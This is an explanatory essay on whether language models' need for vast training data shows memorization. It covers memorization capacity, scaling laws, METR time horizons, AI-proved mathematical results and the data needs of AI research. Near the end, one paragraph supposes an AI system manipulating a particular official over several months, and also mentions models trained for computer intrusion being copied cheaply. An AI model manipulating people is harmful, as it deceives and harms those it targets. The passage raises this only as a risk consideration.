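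Learning over several days is also difficult for models, even when they don't have to start over. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares AI agents with people in programming contests that have no perfect answer, so entrants can keep improving their solutions. The agents, some of which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, levelled off during runs of up to three days. The human contestants kept improving for days, and the ten best overtook the agents. Those ten were exceptional programmers, and newer models may keep improving for longer. Still, Lee and colleagues cite this study when they say a substantial gap remains between people and models that learn in context.

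The best models now need about as little experience as people do to learn a task if its rules fit in a prompt or a learner can work it out in a short session. When a skill has to last and grow, models still need much more experience than people, perhaps hundreds of times as much if Patel's numbers are close to what models need. Most of the tests models do well on are short. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, the longest text in CL-bench equals about three working days of reading and conversation, and most people can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in a few minutes. A new employee has months to learn a job and takes in about four million words in the first year.

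## Whether needing trillions of tokens shows memorizing

There are 810,000 possible addition problems with two three-digit numbers, from 100 + 100 to 999 + 999. A child who learns to carry can solve any of them after a few dozen exercises, while a child who memorizes each answer has to see all 810,000. So if a pupil still gets new problems wrong after half a million exercises, the teacher has good reason to suspect that the pupil is memorizing answers.

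Some people take the size of training corpora as proof that language models memorize. They reason that a system that grasps rules needs few examples, while one that stores cases needs an example of everything. Language models need an enormous number of examples, so on this view they must be storing cases.

François Chollet wrote that language models "work via memorization and interpolation" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Interpolating means estimating an answer from known cases on either side of it, as when a buyer guesses the price of a 60-square-metre flat from the prices of 50- and 70-square-metre flats. Chollet thought this could be very useful for automating familiar tasks but would fail on anything really new.

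By March 2026 his complaint was more specific. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he still calls models "reliant on memorization and retrieval", but grants that they contain many abstractions and more knowledge than any person has. He thinks they lack the ability to combine those abstractions on the spot when faced with something unfamiliar. Having abstractions is very different from storing cases, because an abstraction covers cases the learner has never seen.

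The teacher also had more to go on than the number of exercises, because the pupil still got new sums wrong.

### Reciting, learning slowly and learning a lot

A system that could only recite would need a lot of data, since it could never produce a sentence it hadn't read. But a model that reproduces training text exactly hasn't necessarily memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that later produces those digits may have stored them, or it may have done the multiplication.

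A slow learner of rules needs a lot of data, just as a memorizer does. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks to divide in a number system that wraps round like a clock. If the only numbers are 0 to 6, then 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10 and 10 wraps round to 3. With 113 numbers there are 12,656 such problems. The networks practised repeatedly on a random half of them, or 6,328 examples. A person who understood the rule would need hardly any examples, but large enough networks did eventually solve nearly all the problems in the other half, which they had never seen.

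Some facts, like the name of France's capital, can't be worked out from a rule. If the date when a village got its railway station appears on one web page in a million, a reader has to get through about a million pages to find it, however quickly she learns. A model meant to answer questions about railways, tax law and organic chemistry has to read about all of them, and so would a person. This need for data comes from the amount there is to learn, so it isn't evidence that the model learns inefficiently.

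All of these processes happen in the same model, and counting training tokens can't distinguish them. Measuring how much a model stores does more to tell them apart.

### How much text fits into a model

Morris and colleagues define memorization by how much a model helps to compress a text, since a model that predicts a passage well can encode it in fewer bits. They compare the model with a reference model that can predict English in general but has not specifically learned the passage. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode the passage and the model under test needs only 150, the model under test has memorized 50 bits of it. They count whatever the reference model can also predict as general knowledge of the language.

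To measure how much a model can memorize, the researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings, and training on more strings didn't raise the total. Models of different sizes could store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

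A model with 8 billion parameters, such as the small version of Llama 3, could then hold:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits

Its training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, contains:

15 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 6 × 10¹³ bits

The corpus is about 2,000 times too large to fit. The table repeats the calculation for bigger models. The last row uses Patel's estimate of a frontier model's size and a round number within his range for the amount of training data.

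| Parameters | Capacity at 3.6 bits each | Training text | Information in the text | Text ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits | 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹³ bits | 2,000 |
| 405 billion | 1.5 × 10¹² bits | 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹³ bits | 40 |
| 5 trillion | 1.8 × 10¹³ bits | 100 trillion tokens | 4 × 10¹⁴ bits | 20 |

The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it even to the model in the first row means extrapolating by a factor of 400. Capacity also varies with the model's design and training. Song and Ye used the same general method on their own networks and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The storage size of the parameters, usually 16 bits each, sets a firmer limit. Even if a model could use every bit to store text, the corpus would be about 470 times too large for the 8-billion-parameter model and 9 times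 too large for the 405-billion-parameter one.

So a model can't store most of what it reads. The argument is very strong for small models and weaker for the largest. If Patel's frontier model trained on only 20 trillion tokens, the ratio in the last row would fall to about 4.

Even a small fraction of a huge corpus is a lot of text. The King James Bible's roughly 800,000 words take up a little over 4 million bits, one seven-thousandth of the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. That model could store about 7 billion tokens if it stored nothing else, more than ten times what a keen reader has heard and read by the age of twenty. It has plenty of room for famous passages, which tend to appear many times on the web, and for a great many facts.

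The calculation also doesn't show that whatever isn't stored has turned into understanding. A model could store a few details from each page and learn shallow patterns, such as expecting "sincerely" after "Yours". Those patterns work on letters it has never read, so they count as generalization by Morris and colleagues' measure. Chollet would call them interpolation. The capacity argument rules out the model being an archive of the web, but it does little to weaken the view Chollet held in 2024.

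### When rules replace cases

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, after carefully removing duplicates. Models trained on very little text memorized it, and could always complete a 64-token passage from it when given the first 32 tokens. As the amount of text grew, the models reproduced less and less of it. With the largest amounts, they completed passages from their training data hardly more often than passages outside it, which means the remaining successes came from a general ability to predict how such passages continue.

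Predictions of new text got worse as the amount of training data approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. One explanation is that a model with no room left to store passages separately has to save space by storing what they have in common. If so, training a model of a given size on more data makes it rely less on memorizing.

Memorizing doesn't seem to explain why large models need trillions of tokens, even if a model only starts to generalize once it has no room left to memorize, because large models would fill up early in training. About 7 billion tokens, or one two-thousandth of its corpus, would fill the 8-billion-parameter model. Even the 405-billion-parameter model would be full after less than 3% of the same corpus. The comparison is rough, because commercial models read most of their text only once or a few times, whereas the experiments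 used many passes. But if anything like it holds, a model spends nearly all of its training past the point where it can store everything it reads.

A network can also find a rule without running out of room. Some of the networks that Song and Ye trained had more than enough capacity to memorize all their division problems, but learned the rule straight away. Song and Ye's explanation is that a network does first whichever it can do faster. They measured how long each network took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorize an equal amount of random information. Small networks usually learned the rule faster. Larger networks memorize faster than small ones, so many of them first memorized the training examples and only later became able to solve new ones, a delay called grokking.

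More data favored learning the rule over memorizing first. Song and Ye predicted from their measurements that with more than about 168 numbers in the system, no size of network would consistently memorize first. They then tried 197 and 199 numbers, with more than 19,000 training examples each, and at every network size they tested, at least one of the ten runs learned the rule without a delay. These results show that a network can need a great many examples and still learn the rule, but they come from tiny networks learning one kind of arithmetic, so they can't show how a language model learns tax law.

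The models in BabyLM, the competition with a word limit, show a hint of the same change in language. One of its tests covers the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed", so a model can't have stored the answers. Charpentier and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to "veeded", "ved" and "vode" with people's preferences. The scores barely moved over the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise. A child in a very talkative home hears that many words in one to four years.

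Charpentier and colleagues say only that this is "perhaps" a move from memorization, or from applying a rule too widely, towards real generalization. Results on a similar test with invented adjectives, where the choice is between nouns such as "cormasiveness" and "cormasivity", had no strong link with the amount of training, so the late rise on one test is only suggestive.

### Proofs that nobody had written

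A system that only stores text can't produce a correct proof that nobody has written. Unsolved problems in mathematics are therefore a much harder test than invented verbs, and in 2026 AI systems repeatedly solved them.

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned networks in which every point is linked to every other. However the links are coloured with k colours, a large enough network must contain three points whose links to each other are all the same colour. OpenAI's model proved that the smallest size that guarantees this grows faster than exponentially as k increases. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, writes that he had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

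On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem of all. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof.

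Claude could not have copied this proof from its training data, because mathematicians had spent 167 years looking for one. As late as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution. Mowshowitz mentions one mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has a 940-page manuscript on the same problem, but Masullo is attempting a different proof and says it is far from ready.

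Alpöge deserves part of the credit, since by his own account he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. But he didn't have a proof for Claude to memorize either, so his help doesn't support the claim that Claude only memorizes. Frontier models learn from enormous corpora, and at least some of them can do original mathematics, so needing that much data doesn't show that a system only memorizes.

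A defender of the inference may reply that the new proofs rearrange old ideas, and this reply has some merit. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced that the speed of an idealized fluid under an outside force can become infinite in a finite time. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, sees this as support for his view that mathematicians should take communal pride in such results, because their work made them possible.

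But human mathematicians also build on earlier ideas, and nobody calls the result memorizing. The reply also contradicts Chollet's claim in March that models have the abstractions but can't combine them on something new, because it explains the proofs as new combinations of old ideas.

Evidence from unfamiliar games supports the same conclusion. Chollet said in March that models were "lost" in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but by September GPT-6 Astra was outdoing the median person on most levels. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised an older model's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing its parameters. They had the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The model evidently had most of the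 necessary abilities already and needed a better procedure for combining them.

Chollet had said in advance that a near-perfect score would not make a system human-level, because each game takes only five or ten minutes to learn, while a person learns for decades. That is a fair point about lasting skills, but it doesn't support the claim that models fail without stored answers.

Whether Claude understands its proof is a separate question from whether it memorized it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A Lean version of 76,000 lines followed within days and passed checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein. Collas (2026) had argued in August, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that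 proofs are only the residue of mathematical work and that its real product is human understanding. By that standard, the first version produced very little. But when a student writes a correct and original proof that nobody can follow, it shows that she explained it poorly, which is no evidence that she memorized it.

### Cheap checking and long searches

The best reply for Chollet's side is that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because checking a proof takes a computer almost no effort. One of the people behind the proof checker Lean told Fortune (2026) that a result on the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, had already passed the check by the time he woke up. A system that combines stored fragments more or less at random could produce millions of bad proofs and let the computer discard them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize team describes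 the year's progress similarly, saying that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally.

A checker helps less than this suggests. It can verify that a step is valid, but at any point in a proof, endless valid steps lead nowhere. Suppose a proof needs 100 consecutive useful steps. If a system picks a useful step nine times out of ten, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds, and a computer can easily make that many. If it picks a useful step only half the time, about one attempt in 10³⁰ succeeds, and no computer could make enough attempts. Real searches have better odds because they can back up and try again. But search still works much better when the system already has a good sense of what to try, which the defender says models lack.

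OpenAI's next batch of results also took fairly little computation. In October it released 372 results, most of them complete solutions to open problems and most of the rest solutions to special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in that much language in over three weeks to fifteen months. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so there were nearly ten failures for each success. If the failures used about as many tokens as the successes, each result took no more than a couple of hundred million tokens including failures, which is very few for a blind search.

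There is less evidence about the Riemann proof. Its first version was so long that it may have come from a very large search. Leech and colleagues also point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, along with a compressed summary of the attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had with the others.

If search explained most of the success, models would probably do best at finding counterexamples. Refuting a claim about all objects of some kind takes only one object that breaks it, which suits trial and error. This explanation looked plausible in August, when Gowers noted that models could also find proofs, but that almost all the famous problems they had solved so far had fallen to counterexamples. But counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's batch two months later, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about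 infinitely many zeros.

Easy checking probably matters most during training, before the search begins, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model practise on far more mathematics than people have ever written down. That would help explain why progress in mathematics has been so fast. It would also mean that the models' mathematical skill depends on a kind of practice that is harder to get in law, management and most of medicine.

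Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models show "genuine reasoning depth" only in domains like mathematics and coding, where people have already worked out rigorous abstractions for the models to learn. They think the models generalize poorly elsewhere.

This claim is more careful than Chollet's from 2024, and the new proofs don't contradict it. But it doesn't support the inference that a model is memorizing if it needs so much data. Under this claim, the same model, trained on the same trillions of tokens, would reason deeply about prime numbers but fall back on familiar patterns in a legal dispute, so the number of tokens couldn't show which it was doing.

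## What a data-hungry learner can still achieve

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains that needing huge amounts of training data is little obstacle to building a useful language model, because a company trains the model once and then runs as many copies as customers will pay for. Patel's example is a human programmer who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the site where developers share code, before being fit for a job. Nobody would pay for that education, and a human life is too short to finish it.

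### Paying for training once

Spreading a one-off cost over many uses is called amortization. If training costs T, the learner does the task N times, and each use costs c, then:

cost per task = T/N + c

The numbers in this example are invented. The task is turning an old document into a polished Word file. A person takes a $2,000 course, then spends half an hour on each of 10,000 documents over a career, at $40 an hour. A company spends $10 million on expert examples and computing to train a model, which then costs 50 cents a document to run.

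| Learner | Training cost | Documents | Training cost per document | Total cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $2,000 | 10,000 | $0.20 | $20.20 |
| Model, common kind of document | $10 million | 1 billion | $0.01 | $0.51 |
| Model, format that only one firm uses | $10 million | 50,000 | $200 | $200.50 |

Training the model costs 5,000 times as much as training the person, but on common documents the model breaks even after roughly half a million and ends up about 40 times cheaper. On the one firm's format, the model costs ten times as much as the person.

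If the model needed only a tenth of the examples and its training cost fell to $1 million, the figure in the last row would drop to $20.50, almost the same as the person's price. Under these assumptions, sample efficiency determines how common a task has to be before a company can afford to automate it.

The company that pays for the training may not collect all the revenue. Patel cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, and thinks this is because competitors can cheaply extract training data from a public model's answers. This hurts the company that paid for the training, but it makes the skill cheaper for everyone else, including people who want to misuse it.

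### Tasks that nobody can prepare for

Patel thinks companies can fairly easily add the common tasks of an engineer or accountant to the training data. Other tasks are too rare, or don't exist yet when the model is trained. He thinks software engineering regularly involves such tasks, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

Much of what an employee knows is specific to one employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for an employee. The result doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from unfamiliarity with the organisation rather than from other weaknesses.

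Firms could supply the missing data. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that 1,000 people in one occupation could record about 300 years of experience in four months, using screen recordings and head-mounted cameras. But many firms regard their data as their main advantage over competitors, and AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects exclusive deals, in which an AI trained on a firm's data works only for that firm. Such a deal keeps the data private but loses much of the benefit of amortization, because the training cost is spread over only one firm's uses. These deals make more sense once models need less data, which is when Forethought expects most of them.

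A task can also change after training. Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II. By Bouchard's count, it played 60,000 years of games against itself, while a professional player needs at most 23 years of practice, so the person learns more than 2,500 times as fast. (Using Knoche's figure of 13,300 years, the ratio would be nearly 600.) Some top players suspect that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the same few hundred opponents played it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses. Bouchard concludes that having a skill includes being able to adapt it, and that almost every occupation changes in this way.

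Copies of a model can partly make up for needing more data by pooling their experience. If 100,000 copies each handle one case under a new tax rule on the same day, together they have 100,000 cases to learn from. That helps when many customers face the same change, but not when a single firm reorganises its accounts department.

In robotics, data is scarce even for common tasks. Patel says a person can learn to operate a humanoid robot or a robot arm by remote control within hours. If so, the hardware can already do a good deal of useful work, but it lacks a system that can control it as well as a person does. He adds that millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended tasks. A million hours is about 170 years of waking life. He gives no source for either claim, but robot data is clearly harder to collect than text. A company could copy a trained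 robot controller as easily as a chatbot, but somebody has to produce each hour of demonstration used to train it, whereas people had already written the web for other reasons.

### Whether more computing can make up the difference

Bouchard argued in late 2025 that extra data and computing could not compensate for slow learning, and put the chance of general intelligence before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Part of the argument rests on *How Well Does RL Scale?*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much computing further reinforcement learning would require.

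Ord starts from OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting a model think for 100 times as long typically raises its score on a test of competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised o1's score only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. In general, if a gain requires N times as much thinking, achieving it through reinforcement learning requires N² times as much computing.

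He then compares this with pretraining. Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Other researchers estimate that getting the same improvement from longer thinking takes 1,000 times as much thinking. Squaring that gives a factor of a million for reinforcement learning.

Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. This was possible because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of that cost. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity.

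Bouchard repeats these figures correctly but adds that users might not even notice the improvement. Ord equates it with a whole GPT generation, which users did notice. Ord's estimate is a long extrapolation from a few charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to the results of a much larger study, which used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. An S-shaped curve eventually flattens, so a second millionfold increase with the same method might improve models even less than Ord thought.

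However, Ord's calculation assumes a fixed method and doesn't rule out improving models by having them think longer. Longer thinking raises c in the formula above, the cost of each use, which can't be spread across customers. A company might still gladly pay that cost for a valuable task. The calculation therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Bouchard's, namely that developers could not continue for long just by doing more of the same training.

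Models kept improving without the million data centres. Bouchard had also asked why language models had never produced a correct and new idea in any academic field, but they have since done so with the proofs of 2026.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks improvement by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model takes.

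The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year.

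Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026 but decided by March that this was much too low. The November figure is close to her original prediction, although the tasks have changed, so the comparison is rough.

Outside analysts mostly support the trend but have less confidence in the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

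*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows the two increases as the same size. If anything, this makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

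A bigger concern is how much METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam had to reconstruct METR's side of the comparison from another index of AI ability, and some staff requests may be impossible for anyone. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

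OpenAI's data also show uneven results within a single field. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

Judgment is harder still to train and to test. METR's latest tests included some open-ended tasks, such as designing a new evaluation of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability had clearly accelerated, apparently beginning with the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not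 have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

A time horizon is based on how long a skilled person takes to do a task. It leaves out how long that person took to learn the task and how much data the model needed, which is the most important omission when judging sample efficiency. Two models could both have a horizon of 27 hours even if one had trained on a thousand times as much data as the other. The trend is therefore good evidence that inefficient learners can become competent at long tasks, but almost no evidence about whether they have become more efficient.

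### AI researchers and methods nobody has written about

AI research affects the speed of further progress more than any other task, and models already do part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

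Forethought considers what would happen at a later point, when a company could make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. That milestone depends on output, so AIs could reach it while still learning much less efficiently than people, and Forethought expects them to do so through speed, numbers and wide knowledge.

Such AIs would owe much of their skill to what people had written about present methods. A model learns how the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, works from the original paper and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code that use the idea in different ways. When these AIs invent a replacement for the transformer, none of that material will exist for the new design. A human expert could learn the new design from a few papers and some experiments, but the AIs might be worse at using it than they were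 at using the transformer. Forethought calls this handicap the paradigm tax.

Forethought argues that adding a few AI-written papers about the invention to the next model's training data would not be enough, because the model needs so many examples. It also says that models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people. The AIs would have to produce a large and varied set of explanations, code and worked problems, which takes time and computing power. The company could also improve its training methods or let models learn more from their prompts, as they already do with unfamiliar games.

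Because these remedies exist, Forethought's author expects a delay rather than a halt. Progress could also still accelerate despite the paradigm tax. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 8 and about 5 months without the tax. If the tax makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and about 8 months, so each still takes less time than the one before. The author would be surprised if the tax and the difficulty of producing better-than-human training data together more than doubled the length of the process.

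This depends on the tax staying about the same from one advance to the next. If it grew, so that the three advances took 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long as they otherwise would, each would take about 18 months and the acceleration would vanish. That could happen if every new method took the AIs further from anything people had written about. Forethought expects the tax to shrink instead, because learning methods should improve along the way until the AIs no longer depend on human writing. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on that improvement coming early enough.

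Forethought is less optimistic about the period before AI research is automated. It says a shortage of data could significantly delay that automation, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little material that demonstrates good research judgment. METR's results on designing evaluations are consistent with that concern.

### Learning quickly and being able to do a lot

Today's models don't meet Bouchard's strict definition of general intelligence, no matter how many theorems they prove. But we can't infer from this how long the gap will last.

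If intelligence means the range of tasks a system can perform, inefficient learning matters only because it makes training expensive and leaves out tasks too rare to justify the expense. A system could then become generally intelligent without ever learning as efficiently as a person, provided somebody paid for enough training and few tasks were left out.

The definition used here lies between the two. It requires a system to learn, though not from as little data as a person needs. But some tasks, such as taking over a colleague's half-finished project, offer only a little data, and a system that can't learn from it will fail at them. The remaining dispute is therefore partly about how often jobs require learning from so little data. Bouchard thinks nearly all jobs require it constantly, while Patel thinks it varies a lot between jobs, but neither gives a figure.

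A system can be dangerous without meeting any of these definitions. Breaking into computers suits an inefficient learner, because millions of machines run the same software and a program can check whether an attack worked. A developer could spend a fortune training a model to do it, and anyone who obtained a copy would get the skill for almost nothing. Poor sample efficiency gives very little protection against this kind of danger. It gives some protection against a system manipulating one particular official over several months, because the system would get few chances to learn what works on that person.

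## How far bigger models and better methods reduce the need for data

Developers can reduce the data a model needs by making it bigger or changing how they train it. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, roughly 20 times the 5 trillion parameters that Patel estimates for a frontier model. If bigger learners need less data, size alone may explain why people can learn from so few words.

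### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call the Chinchilla law after a model the team built with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. The other letters are constants. With the 2022 exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data shrinks the third by about 18%.

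A bigger model can make up for less data only by shrinking the second term, which can't fall below zero, so the saving has a limit. To find it, start with a compute-optimal model, whose developers have divided a fixed amount of computing between size and data so as to get the lowest loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a model that is 1% bigger has to make do with about 1% less data. At the best division this swap no longer changes the loss, which happens when:

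α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term. If N grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can rise to (1 + β/α) times its old value before the loss is back where it started. That allows D to shrink by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 exponents, the limit is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or millions. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, lower the limit to about 7.

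The limit is higher for models that are small relative to the amount of text they are trained on. Many models are built this way because smaller models cost less to run. The table uses the 2024 constants.

| Model | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Tokens needed with unlimited parameters | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 0.173 | 0.032 | 0.09 trillion | 170 times |
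| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 0.044 | 0.032 | 1.4 trillion | 11 times |
| 5 trillion (Patel's estimate) | 100 trillion | 0.018 | 0.016 | 12 trillion | 8 times |

Size therefore explains much of why small models need so much data, which supports Knoche's point about the small computers in self-driving cars. It explains much less of the largest models' need for data. By this formula, a model with 100 trillion parameters, as many as the brain has synapses, would still need about 21 trillion tokens to match the model in the last row.

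### Stretching the law to a brain

A person who has heard 200 million words has taken in about 270 million tokens, or one for every 370,000 synapses. A compute-optimal model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Among the 2022 runs, the five with the fewest tokens per parameter all had less than 0.4, and some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar amounts of computing. Besiroglu and colleagues left those five runs out of their fit because the formula described them badly. The brain's ratio of tokens to synapses is more than 100,000 times lower than 0.4.

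Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, studied how the law fails in unbalanced cases like these. In two large sets of training runs, its errors grew to several percent where models were very large for their data or very small for it. They got better predictions from a formula that raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This changes the argument from brain size little, because the same sum sits inside the brackets, so k drops out of the derivation and the limit is still (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the new exponents, the limit is about 7.7 for one set of runs and 2.7 for the other. The old formula, fitted to the same runs, gives 14 and 8. The limit is evidently hard to estimate precisely, but all four values are far below 10,000. If the two exponents were equal, a limit of 10,000 would require β to be about 0.075, less than a third of the smallest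 value in any of these fits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original advice on dividing computing between model size and data holds up well when the details of the analysis change.

A more serious difficulty is that D measures both how much distinct text a model saw and how much training it had, because the models in the 2022 study saw each passage only once. A learner with little text can reread it, but a law fitted to single readings can't predict how much a very large network would gain from rereading.

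Loss may also be the wrong measure. Taken literally, the law implies that a brain-sized network trained once on a person's lifetime of words would predict text no better than an ordinary model with about 75 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens. People may well have a high loss too. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. People's advantage lies in reasoning and practical skill, and a calculation that holds the loss constant doesn't show how much data those would need.

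Gwern proposes that size explains human efficiency, but only when combined with an unusual way of training. If a network has far more parameters than examples and is updated in very large steps, it might keep jumping out of solutions that merely memorize the data and end up in one that generalizes. Gwern calls the idea "unlikely" and suggests testing it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. The amount of computation would be feasible, since one pass over 270 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, half as many as training GPT-3 took. Holding the parameters in memory would be harder, because at 2 bytes each they fill 200 terabytes.

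The evidence from biology is mixed. According to the same essay, people with much smaller brains than average often manage perfectly well, and children can recover from losing a very large part of the brain. The Chinchilla law would predict this if synapses worked like parameters. With so little data, halving the synapses would raise the size term only from 0.0065 to 0.0083, while the data term would stay at 1.7. But that would also mean the extra synapses contribute little.

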